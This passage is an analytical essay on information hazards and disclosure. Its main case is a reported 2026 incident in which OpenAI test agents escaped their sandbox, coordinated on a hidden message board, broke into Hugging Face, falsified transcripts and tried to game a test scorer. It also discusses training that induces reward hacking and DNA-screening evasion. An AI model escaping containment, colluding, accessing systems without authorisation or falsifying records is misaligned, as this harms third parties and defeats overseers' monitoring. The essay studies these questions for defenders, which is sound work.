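An announcement can also direct attackers' effort. If only one model has the capability, criminals know which model's accounts to steal, and spies know which weights to target. In a broader example from Bostrom, public debate about defence concentrates on viruses, and an adversary concludes that viruses are a better weapon than explosives or chemicals. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett et al., 2018) reports that even a ban can have this effect. When other countries publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan took it as a sign that Western powers thought the weapons useful, and developed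 its own.

Staying silent about a danger also has risks. In 2001 Australian researchers looking for a way to control mice published a paper on a modified mousepox virus that killed vaccinated animals. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so the result suggested that a smallpox vaccine might also fail. Lewis and colleagues report that the Australian government favoured publication largely because another laboratory might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising the danger. Some scientists thought the paper should not have been published, while others credited it with prompting work on smallpox drugs. If it did, the warning greatly benefited defenders.

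### What al-Qaeda's memo supports

Lewis and colleagues also write, citing a magazine article, that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote the relevant message in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*. On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote to the head of its military committee about a book he had been reading on biological weapons. He wrote that al-Qaeda had become aware of such weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them", through its frequent warnings that people could easily make them from ordinary materials. Al-Qaeda began the programme the following month.

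This is unusually direct evidence of an attention hazard, since attackers rarely write down where they got an idea. Pita and Gunaratna suggest that al-Zawahiri may have been thinking of a 1997 television appearance by William Cohen, the US defence secretary. Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population.

The memo is weaker evidence that the warnings caused the programme. George Tenet, a former head of the CIA, traced al-Qaeda's interest to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. Al-Qaeda's formal structure already included a committee on weapons of mass destruction, and Osama bin Laden had called acquiring such weapons a religious duty in 1998. Al-Zawahiri may have meant only that the warnings made germ weapons seem more practical than he had assumed,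 since he can hardly have meant that nobody in al-Qaeda had thought about weapons of mass destruction before.

If so, they misled him. The programme had a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, and the microbiologist al-Qaeda recruited could not obtain a dangerous strain. Al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000, and his successor had to abandon the laboratory after the American-led invasion of Afghanistan in October 2001. Bostrom's definition covers only true information, so the memo is an awkward example of an information hazard. The weapons were dangerous, but al-Zawahiri seems to have been drawn to the claim that they were easy to make, and al-Qaeda struggled to make them.

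A developer announcing a dangerous capability can avoid this mistake by also reporting the difficulties the model had. If Larkfield's model broke into the network only after an expert had set up the tools and corrected it twice, saying so makes the announcement more accurate and less attractive to the gang.

### The bird flu papers

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. He called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. The natural virus rarely infected people but often killed those it infected. Lewis and colleagues cite World Health Organization figures of 454 deaths among 860 confirmed cases since 2003. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who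 ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result with a different experiment. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both papers. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* explains that the board could only advise, because it had no legal power over publication. In December 2011 it voted unanimously that the journals should leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. Under this tiered-access plan, authorised researchers would still get those details, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*.

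In *Adaptations of Avian Flu Virus Are a Cause for Concern*, Berns, Casadevall and their fellow board members (2012) explained the board's reasons. They judged the potential harm to be "of unusually high magnitude" and greater than the benefits of full publication. Their main worry was deliberate misuse. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the risk that other laboratories might repeat the work and have an accident was a secondary concern, at least at first.

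Supporters of publication argued that laboratories tracking bird flu needed to know which mutations to look for. All of Fouchier's mutations already existed in natural strains, though not together in one strain, so the virus might have been evolving toward that combination on its own. Lewis and colleagues suggest treating nature as one of the bad actors, because secrecy meant to stop a terrorist could also make the natural virus harder to monitor.

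In February 2012, a meeting at the World Health Organization ended with a letter from 22 scientists and health officials in 11 countries calling for full publication. The US government then asked the board to review revised versions of both papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that on 30 March the board voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's after further revision.

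The people involved gave two kinds of reason for the reversal. Francis Collins, the director of the National Institutes of Health, wrote that the board had considered clarifications in the papers, unpublished data on the disease and relevant security information (*NIH Statement*, reprinted by the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy, 2012). Kawaoka told Scientific American, in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, that he thought the board had come to better understand the public health value of his work. The other reason was practical. Kenneth Berns, a board member, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that redaction could not work because there was no good international way to get the details to the people who needed them, and "no agency was willing to take it on".

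If the board had learned that the viruses were less dangerous than it thought, it was right to change its mind. Berns's explanation is more worrying. If nobody would run the access scheme, the board had to either give the details to everyone or withhold them from the laboratories tracking the disease. That choice could have led it to recommend full publication of a paper that six members still thought should not appear in that form.

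The board was also too late to protect the most general information, which was that the experiment had worked. Fouchier had already announced this, and newspapers had repeated his description of the virus. A well-equipped government laboratory then knew that the goal was reachable. Redaction could only have slowed people who couldn't work out the rest. Lewis and colleagues add that public outrage over a dangerous paper spreads its contents further, shows attackers which methods experts fear most, and can reward a scientist who wants attention.

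### AI-designed proteins and DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to check whether a customer has ordered something dangerous. In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft, working with the biochemist David Baker, used AI to redesign a known toxin and sent the new sequences to four DNA companies. Nearly all the potentially harmful sequences passed the screening, according to The Tech (2025).

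The researchers took their paper to a workshop that October. Greg McKelvey, who led biosecurity work at the US National Security Council, told them they probably did not want to distribute it. The public account, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science* almost two years later. By then, a group that included screening companies had written and installed software patches. GlobalSpec reports that the patched software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial. The sequences were computer predictions, so it is unclear how well the proteins would have worked.

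Waiting two years was probably right, although that is a long time to leave people unaware of a danger, especially as the design software was open source and someone else could have found the same weakness. An announcement in 2023 that AI could get dangerous orders past the screening would have been enough to interest an attacker, even without the sequences. The people who could make the repair were also few enough to contact privately, unlike the bird flu laboratories. Once they had made it, the announcement was much less useful to an attacker, except against companies that had not updated their software.

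The repair has limits. One scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre welcomed the early discovery but pointed out that the software screens for known proteins of concern. It is harder to predict the danger of a protein that nobody has made before.

People who still need details after publication need different ones. A company that sells screening software needs the redesigned sequences to test its product. A biologist checking the study would also need the computer code. A legislator deciding whether to make screening compulsory needs only the detection rates before and after the repair, which can safely be public. A tiered access scheme therefore has to settle who may apply for each part and who judges the applications. It is convenient to have the discoverers judge them, since they know the material best, but they may compete with the applicants or may not want anyone to find their mistakes.

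A case in 2013 shows what can go wrong when too few people get access. Researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that they said existing antitoxins could not neutralise, and the journal let them withhold its genetic sequence. This made it harder for other groups to work on a treatment. It also delayed the discovery that the original claims were wrong. When other laboratories eventually received samples of the bacterium, their results contradicted the reported sequence and showed that an existing antitoxin could neutralise the toxin. Lewis and colleagues conclude that too much caution can get in the way of assessing a risk.

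### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it did not plan to release generally. *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to the announcement, the model found nearly all of the flaws described there without human steering, and it also wrote many working exploits.

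Anthropic named three affected programs whose makers had already repaired the flaws. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published only cryptographic fingerprints of the details, so that it could later prove it had known them. It also withheld the model from the public. It gave access for defensive work to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software.

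*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic was most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. Readers of the April announcement therefore learned that such attacks were possible and which model could build them. Soon afterwards, people gained unauthorised access to the model through a contractor. The announcement may have drawn them to it, but the fact that they gained access doesn't establish that.

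Anthropic argued that similar capabilities would soon spread to people less committed to using them safely. If that was true, capable attackers learned little from the announcement that they would not have learned within months, and defenders gained time to prepare. Private access to the model helped the largest software makers more than any public warning could, because a company cannot repair a flaw without knowing what it is. For smaller organisations outside the programme, the public warning was mostly a reason to install updates faster.

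Bruce Schneier and David Lie objected in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that a private company, Anthropic, was deciding which infrastructure to defend first when it chose which organisations could use the model. The model was probably weakest on specialised software, such as software for medical devices and industrial controls, because it had seen less of it in training, but an attacker who knew such a system well could make up for that weakness. Schneier and Lie therefore wanted academics and specialists in those fields to have access, though wider access would also have created more accounts for an intruder to steal.

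Anthropic has since made access more systematic. In October it launched three tiers of its Cyber Verification Program. Security professionals can apply to use its most capable models with fewer restrictions, though Anthropic still decides who qualifies. Unlike the bird flu plan, which would have controlled who could read about a capability, these tiers control who can use one.

### Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" cyber capability in its Astra model. It had reached that conclusion the night before. The public already knew that Astra existed, because OpenAI had just publicised its solutions to ten long-running mathematical problems, as SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026).

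A model reaches this level, the highest in OpenAI's safety framework, if it can either find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

The August post included no test scores or examples of flaws. OpenAI said it was publishing because it wanted to be open with the public and with safety and security researchers. It also said it was still strengthening protection of the model's weights and had paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements. Outsiders could not use Astra at that point, so the immediate danger was theft. OpenAI had effectively told thieves which weights to look for before it had finished improving their protection. A short delay would have reduced that risk, although thieves could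 already tell from the mathematical results that Astra was worth stealing.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and outlined its evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test of exploit-writing. OpenAI was concerned the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws. In separate expert-led sessions, Astra compromised a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system. OpenAI named neither product and left further details of its safety tests for a later document.

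OpenAI was less careful when it named the browser component used in its newer test and added that Astra had found and used two unknown flaws during the test. The company was still reporting those flaws to the software's maintainers, and attackers could reasonably guess where to look for them. This probably helped attackers very little, since researchers had just disclosed 20 serious flaws in that component over three months and anyone would expect more. But OpenAI could have made the same point about Astra's ability without mentioning the two flaws until they were fixed.

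As with Mythos, OpenAI planned to give the most advanced hacking abilities first to a small group of testers, and later to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. By 4 September, Thailand's computer emergency team had passed on the warning in *Preparing for Impact* (2026), which advised organisations to prepare for changes in AI-driven attacks. The warning was useful, but organisations had no specific flaw to fix.

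### Warning or advertising

When a company announces that its model is too dangerous to release widely, it is also claiming that the model is very capable. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* accepts that Anthropic's caution may be justified but sees "elements of a publicity stunt" in the limited release. The article argues that the company loses little by creating excitement before a wider launch, as long as the model is better than its competitors. Critics could also point to Anthropic's announcement, which included the price participants would pay once their free credits ran out and presented the danger as another reason for the United States and its allies to keep their lead in AI.

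Other critics focused on missing numbers. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* points out that the model's 244-page technical document gives no count of the unknown flaws it found and no false-alarm rate. Schneier and Lie called the published examples a "highlight reel". Anthropic had reported that security contractors agreed with 89% of the model's severity ratings in a check of roughly 200, but that figure does not measure how often the model reported flaws in sound code. A tool that produced ten false alarms for every real flaw would still need an expert to sort them out, and would be much less useful to a beginner than the announcement suggests.

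Schneier and Lie also report that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's examples with smaller, cheaper public models. This weakens the claim that Mythos was exceptional but does not disprove it, because recognising a flaw that someone has already described is easier than finding it in millions of lines of code. The result also suggests that attackers could do some of this work without Mythos, once they knew what to look for.

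Marketing alone does not explain these announcements. Anthropic gave up general sales of its strongest model, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* reports that independent evaluations of Mythos also found significant advances. A company can expect to profit from an accurate warning, so its motive is weak evidence about whether the warning is true.

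Performance figures would be a better guide. SingerLewak's *Anthropic's Mythos Preview* (2026) notes that outsiders could only partly test the strongest claims, because many of the flaws had not yet been repaired. That is a good reason to withhold the flaws, but not the rate of false alarms, the number of failed attempts or the amount of expert help the model needed. An attacker might use those figures to decide whether the model was worth pursuing, but the announcement had already described it as better than all but the most skilled humans, and poor results might have put some attackers off.

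## Publishing loss-of-control events: human imitators and AI models trained on the reports

Even if no criminal was involved in a loss-of-control event, one could study reports of what the AI agent did and try to make another agent do it. AI models might also learn the behaviour if the reports end up in their training data. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is a good case for judging both risks because the victim, the developer and an outside investigator all published detailed accounts of it.

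### The intrusion

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The company had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and had put each agent in a closed environment meant to keep it off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began leaving one another messages in an internal store of software packages. On 8 July they exploited a previously unknown flaw in the store to reach the internet, where they later found working credentials belonging to Hugging Face users. Between 11 and 13 July they used the credentials, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to break into parts of the site's production infrastructure.

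Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone outside the test. They had inferred that Hugging Face might hold material that would help them pass the test. Investigators from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) records that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators found that roughly 95% of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had not planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose public version has more safeguards.

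### Four accounts of one attack

Hugging Face published its first notice on 16 July, before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. It published a much longer technical timeline on 27 July, and *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the summary. OpenAI's 38-page report and METR's 91-page report both came out on 26 August.

| Level | Hugging Face, 16 July | Hugging Face, 27 July | OpenAI | METR |
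|---|---|---|---|---|
| That it happened | An AI agent system of unknown origin broke in. | The agent was OpenAI's. | OpenAI's agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems. | About 700 agents took part. |
| Effects | The intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials. | The only customer content it reached was five datasets connected with the test. | Agents ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. | METR did not assess the damage. |
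| Cause | Hugging Face's system for processing datasets had weaknesses. | The agent was trying to cheat on a test. | Some tasks were impossible, and training had rewarded similar conduct. | Agents joined in to help one another fool the test's automatic scorer. |
| Method | Two kinds of flaw, in one sentence | Each stage of the attack | A dated sequence of steps, naming the vulnerable components | How agents divided the work and tried to falsify their records |
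| Working material | None | Samples of code | Fragments such as file paths | Some of the agents' messages and recorded reasoning |

The first notice gave a few details of the method, but Hugging Face had already closed the flaws it described. The company could say very little about the cause because it could see only what the intruder did on its own systems, and it could not tell whether the model behind the attack was a jailbroken commercial one or an open-weight one. The attack looked like the work of a single agent system until OpenAI and METR examined the side it came from.

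The fuller accounts also changed the explanation of the agents' motive. Hugging Face believed that the agent wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI describes the attack in much the same way. METR had the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning, and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Many of the agents were already confident that their own task had no solution. This is useful to other organisations that host test material, because an agent looking for clues about scoring could still target a site that had removed every answer.

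METR's account of false records is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the agents' records affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all of them small tests. The two may be describing different sets of logs. Anyone who relies on such transcripts needs to know that some contain false entries, and for most readers the percentage would have been enough. METR also explained how the agents made the false entries, which could help another developer check its own records but could also help someone who wanted an agent to hide its actions.

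OpenAI could redact METR's report before publication, and METR attributes most of the redactions it mentions to intellectual property concerns. For example, OpenAI allowed at most thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. Readers can therefore infer little from the omissions about which details OpenAI considered dangerous.

### What helped defenders

Hugging Face's report was the least detailed but gave the most practical advice, which was that other companies should choose and check, before an attack, an open-weight model they can run on their own machines. Hugging Face had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, which meant sending them large quantities of real attack commands. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2,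 an open-weight model it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. This also kept the stolen credentials in the attacker's records from leaving its systems.

METR later had the same problem when the safety classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol interfered with its analysis, until OpenAI provided a version of the model without them. METR calls that access crucial to its work. Most companies under attack could not get a developer to do that overnight. An attacker learns almost nothing from this advice, except perhaps that an unprepared victim will be slow to work out what happened.

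Hugging Face also told users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity, which users could do without knowing anything about the method.

OpenAI's report is more useful to other AI developers, especially where it deals with causes. OpenAI found that 198 of its 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%) had never been correctly solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they could work on a task for longer. Developers can use these findings by removing impossible tasks from their tests or stopping agents that have been stuck for a long time.

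OpenAI reports two further results that other developers might use. Giving the agents the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in its products could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. METR did not check either figure. These results would help a criminal very little, since a criminal would leave out the protective instructions.

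Some of the most important passages for the public concern warnings OpenAI missed. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) highlights an alert on 27 June that staff traced to agents using a message board. The staff on duty decided the test did not need to stop. A month earlier, another team had seen an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without permission. These facts take up a few paragraphs of a 38-page report, and OpenAI could have published them without naming any vulnerable component.

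It is less clear how much defenders gained from the detailed method. The security company Elastic used the detail to match each stage in Hugging Face's timeline to alerts that its customers can switch on. But Elastic has a product to sell, and it says that its existing rules already watched for these types of behaviour. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) gave guidance produced by a group of security chiefs and reviewed by hundreds of them. It came out on the same day as the timeline, which left them little time to study the method in detail.

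### What an imitator could learn

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) writes in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that Hugging Face's timeline "doubles as a crash-course in modern adversarial security approaches". But he calls the sequence a classic attack pattern, and Hugging Face's team thought a human could have found and used the same flaws. The timeline would therefore have taught experts little and helped moderately skilled attackers most.

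Human imitators could no longer use the same route into Hugging Face, which had repaired its site before it published anything. But the package store was OpenAI's own copy of Artifactory, a JFrog product that other organisations also run. JFrog had released a corrected version by 28 July, with eight flaws credited to OpenAI staff, and OpenAI's detailed report came out four weeks later. The report put organisations that had not updated by then at greater risk, as slow updaters were in the older software studies.

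The new element in these reports is how the agents worked together. METR describes coordinating agents that handed out hundreds of assignments, and rules that agents adopted to avoid interfering with one another. This is a template hazard, because someone else could organise agents in the same way with different tools. But the idea of having several agents share a job was already known. OpenAI trains its models to do it with an official collaboration tool, and a criminal could probably build something similar without reading about a version that arose by accident.

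The reports also leave out the most important component, the model. OpenAI has shut down and locked away the research model that drove the attack. An imitator would need another model of similar ability, with its safeguards removed or defeated, and the money to run hundreds of copies for days. Anyone who could get all that would have little trouble working out what the reports explain.

OpenAI expects something like imitation. In a heading in its report, it warns that threat actors "may" adopt groups of autonomous agents, and in the text below it says more firmly that they will refine such groups and use them deliberately. OpenAI calls this a credible near-term threat, but it bases the forecast on how fast AI is improving and gives no example of anyone who has done it. The forecast would be just as plausible if OpenAI had not published the report, because it depends mainly on criminals getting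 better models.

Even if all four accounts had left out the code, some of it would have been available elsewhere. The agents had stored their tools and the files they stole in public places while they worked. *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, by the security company HiddenLayer, reports that the company's automated monitoring found two of these public repositories during the attack, catalogued 547 items in them and downloaded 510, including the source code of dozens of separately named groups of tools. A criminal watching the same repositories could have downloaded the same files.

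This is a good reason to find and remove such material before announcing an incident. On 20 July, the day before its first public statement, OpenAI began removing files from one outside account that the agents had used. If it had announced the incident first, curious readers could have looked for the files while they were still there.

### Has anyone copied the attack?

As of late November 2026, there appears to be no documented case of anyone using these reports to build a similar attack. This is only mildly reassuring, because the fullest accounts had been out for just three months, a successful imitator would have no reason to name the source, and a victim might never learn that agents were involved.

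A later attack by AI agents would not prove imitation either, because attackers were already using them. Clark's *AI agent at the wheel* describes an intrusion, reported before the one at Hugging Face, in which an attacker's AI agent started from a software flaw and extracted an internal database within an hour. Other developers' disclosures are just as easy to misread as evidence of imitation. Anthropic and Meta both said in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that their models had broken into real systems during tests, but those incidents may have happened before the attack.

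Better evidence would be a distinctive detail that an attacker could hardly have invented independently, such as an unusual file name or a copied mistake. Investigators could also check whether attempts against the components OpenAI named rose suddenly compared with attempts against similar components it did not name. Companies that monitor attacks probably already have some of this data. The comparison would be harder to interpret if a flaw also appeared in JFrog's release notes, since attackers might have learned of it there.

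### Agents that read while they work

The evidence that AI agents themselves use published material is much stronger. On 19 July, agents in another OpenAI test noticed that the machine they were running on had a recently published flaw. They retrieved a public exploit for the flaw, adapted it and took control of the machine. This is a documented case of a published exploit helping an attack, although the attacker was an AI system and the exploit was unrelated to any AI incident report.

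Agents also copied one another. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to extract private information from Hugging Face's servers. A second agent reproduced the technique and posted its version on the message board, and hundreds of agents then dropped other work to join the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours, over 90% joined in. They had the skill to use the technique and a reason to try it, and nobody had fixed the flaw yet, so they faced almost none of the obstacles that usually stop readers of a report from carrying out an attack. Human readers of a public website are very different from these agents, but if a criminal is running a large group of agents, only one of them has to find a useful report for the others to copy the technique.

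The paper that introduced ExploitGym seems to have influenced the attack as well. After reading it, agents concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts to see whether they had obtained each answer in the intended way. OpenAI's version made no such check, and METR thinks the agents could have cheated successfully within hours using a shortcut they had already found. Instead, many spent days looking for ways to pass the supposed check, which led them to Hugging Face. Nobody could reasonably have foreseen this when publishing the paper, and the same agents might have found another reason to misbehave. Still, the incident shows that AI agents can act on a technical document written for researchers and misapply it.

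METR worried about a milder version of this problem in its own work. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. METR could not rule out that reading so many examples of collusion would make the analysing agents more inclined to collude. It did not catch them lying, but was not confident that it would have. It found that they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and that one summary failed to make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive.

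### Training on text about misbehaviour

In these cases the agents read the text during their tasks. Text that a model reads during training may also affect it. Anthropic tested this in an experiment by Hu and colleagues, which it published in January 2025 as *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task in a way its designers didn't intend, which OpenAI's agents were also attempting in July.

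The researchers wrote two large collections of artificial documents, one stating that Anthropic's model Claude often engages in reward hacking and the other stating that it does not. Neither collection gave instructions. The researchers trained models of five sizes on each collection, without transcripts of an AI cheating, and compared them with models trained on neither. One task tested for political flattery, meaning answers that match the user's views. Another tested whether the model would mislead users or ignore restrictions while writing. In the last, the model could exploit weaknesses in the code that graded its work.

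In the largest model, training on the documents that described Claude as a cheat roughly doubled the rate of reward hacking. In the biggest models, the share of cases where the written reasoning showed signs of thinking about how to earn a reward also rose, from under 1% to below 10%. Training on the other collection reduced reward hacking to below the level of the untreated models.

General statements had a surprisingly large effect. Training a model on "Claude often cheats" should make it better at completing sentences about Claude cheating, but would not necessarily make it cheat more often. If the result holds more widely, an editor could remove every technical detail from a report on a loss-of-control event and still leave the part that influences a model, which is the statement that AI systems behave this way.

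The researchers then gave the models Anthropic's standard training in being helpful, honest and harmless, which removed all of the increase in reward hacking, within the margin of error. This is the best reason for calm, since developers put nearly all commercial models through similar training.

But later training can also make the problem worse, depending on what it rewards. OpenAI reviewed its records and found that training had sometimes rewarded the research model for breaking out of a task's limits. In one example, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software found a way to reach the original and copied it, which raised its score. Over one training run, the agents probed their surroundings more and more often. They had also trained during a period when an earlier message board was available. None of this required the model to have read about misbehaving AI. A developer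 that wants to prevent a repeat should probably check its rewards before worrying about what is on the internet.

### How much text it would take

Together, the artificial documents in the experiment were far longer than any incident report. The larger collection contained 150 million tokens, though most of the change had appeared after 59 million. At 400 words a page, METR's 91-page report comes to about 36,000 words, or some 49,000 tokens. It would take roughly 1,200 reports of that length to reach 59 million tokens.

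News stories and online arguments about an incident add to the total text, and a famous case could produce a great deal of it, but a large commercial model is trained on vastly more text about everything else. Hu and colleagues described their set-up as close to a worst case because the models were trained on a high concentration of text conveying a single message. No published incident report comes close to that concentration by itself.

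A developer that published all its raw transcripts for the sake of openness would add far more to future training data than one that published a long report with thirty excerpts. METR says that the transcripts from the July attack were often many millions of tokens long, and it had about 1,300 of them. At three million tokens each, twenty would contain as much text as the part of Anthropic's collection that produced most of the effect. Transcripts also show an AI system misbehaving step by step, while the experiment used only descriptions. That might make transcripts more influential, but the experiment did not test this.

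### Filters and marker strings

The simplest way for a publisher to keep a document out of training data is to add a marker string, a long random sequence of characters that is very unlikely to occur anywhere else. Before training a model, a developer searches the data for the string and discards every document that contains it. The string is easy to add, and human readers can ignore it.

A marker string works only if it is copied along with the text. Schneier's post reproduces the summary of Hugging Face's timeline, and Willison's reproduces some of the code. If Hugging Face had put a marker string at the foot of its page, neither excerpt would have carried it unless the writers had copied it too. A news story or a translation would lose the string as well. Developers also have to choose to search for it, and a company that collects text carelessly may not. The string creates a small attention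 hazard, because an attacker could search the web for it to find documents that somebody thought were sensitive.

Marker strings therefore do little to keep news of an incident from AI models, but they work fairly well for raw transcripts, which are too long for most people to quote at length. Anyone who publishes such transcripts has little reason to leave a marker string out. A website can also require readers to log in to see them, which stops most automated collection. Neither step helps when an agent finds a document during a task, as OpenAI's agents found the public exploit.

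A developer can instead filter its data by content. This catches summaries and translations, and publishers do not have to label anything. But a filter that removes every account of AI misconduct will also remove a lot of useful writing on computer security. Hugging Face needed a model that understood attacks to investigate one, and a model trained on heavily filtered text might be worse at that job. Investigators could solve much of this problem by giving the model the relevant reports when they need its help, but METR's worry about agents that read too many transcripts would then apply.

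After the July attack, OpenAI said it would improve its filtering of synthetic data, meaning text that AI models produce for training. This addresses a risk that does not depend on publication. If the research model had written training material for other models at OpenAI, its habits could have spread to them. METR's investigation did not cover whether OpenAI would have used the model in that way.

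### Accounts of good behaviour

Developers could add text instead of removing it. Anthropic's second collection reduced reward hacking, and OpenAI plans to include more material early in training about the risks of destructive actions and unauthorised access. Unlike filtering, this has the advantage that the model still learns that such incidents happen. It also shows the model what to do when a task turns out to be impossible, such as reporting the problem and stopping.

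Setting a good example for future models is a job for the developer's training team, and it would be a mistake to write incident reports for that purpose. A report can mention an agent that held back, such as the Anthropic research model that stopped its own attack. But the finding from July is that most of the agents that used the board joined the attack. A report that played this down to set a better example would mislead the people who decide how closely to supervise AI agents.

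### Keeping threat descriptions private

If text about misbehaviour can influence models, researchers who think of a new way for AI to go wrong could tell senior staff at the leading developers instead of writing about it in public. The developers would then train their models against it. This would also keep the idea from human imitators.

The main objection to secrecy is that it slows safety research. Researchers outside the large companies would not know which dangers the companies took most seriously, so they would find it harder to do useful work on them. Public discussion also corrects mistakes. The first explanations of the July attack were incomplete, and METR improved on them because OpenAI let METR's investigators see the evidence. METR expects that its own AI-assisted analysis contains errors it has not found, and other researchers can look for them only in what METR was able to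 publish.

Withholding details is easier to defend when an idea is new, when only a specialist would think of it, or when the result would be exceptionally severe. A hypothetical way for an AI system to make a biological weapon might meet all three conditions. The July attack meets them much less well. OpenAI has studied reward hacking for about a decade, and METR notes that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. OpenAI's agents left their first message of this kind in May, more than two months before anyone published a detailed report they could have learned from.

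## Delayed publication and coordinated disclosure

In coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a dangerous flaw first tells those who can fix it, then publishes after a fix or on an agreed date. The agreed period of silence is called an embargo. The practice comes from software security, and it works only if somebody can repair the flaw before attackers find it, which is often harder to arrange for AI.

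### From private report to publication

Suppose an outside researcher finds a universal jailbreak for Larkfield's chatbot and wants to publish it. She first needs somewhere to report it, but many AI vendors have no channel for this. Piao and colleagues found that only 18% mentioned AI risks in their disclosure policies. Jailbreaks were among the problems vendors most often excluded.

If Larkfield does accept reports, it should confirm that hers has arrived. A researcher who hears nothing can't tell whether the company is fixing the flaw or has lost the email. Anthropic faces the same problem when it reports flaws in other organisations' software. From January 2027, it will aim to call in an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

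Larkfield's engineers then have to reproduce the jailbreak themselves. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers flaws OpenAI finds in other organisations' software, is a reasonable guide to what they need: the likely impact, the affected versions, and steps for reproducing the flaw. For a jailbreak, the researcher should also say how often it worked, because Larkfield may otherwise close the case after three failed attempts.

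Meanwhile, someone has to find out who else is affected. If the jailbreak also works on four competitors' models, those developers need the prompt too. Companies that build products on Larkfield's model may need a warning. This step is easy to skip because Larkfield has little commercial reason to help its competitors and the researcher may not know whom to contact.

The embargo lasts until Larkfield has a fix that also stops variants of the jailbreak, or until the agreed date, whichever comes first. It should also end early if attackers are already using the flaw, since silence then mostly keeps the victims uninformed. Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, followed its *90+30 policy* until this month. The policy normally gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw, but only seven if attackers were already exploiting it.

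At release, the researcher explains what was wrong, whom it affected and whether the fix works. Some companies make release automatic so that nobody has to negotiate each case. In *Expanding Transparency*, Google announces that it will publish bug reports that it receives from 1 December 2026 and that earn a reward of $10,000 or more, at least 30 days after the bug is fixed. The people who reported the bugs can suggest edits before publication.

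### Why deadlines exist

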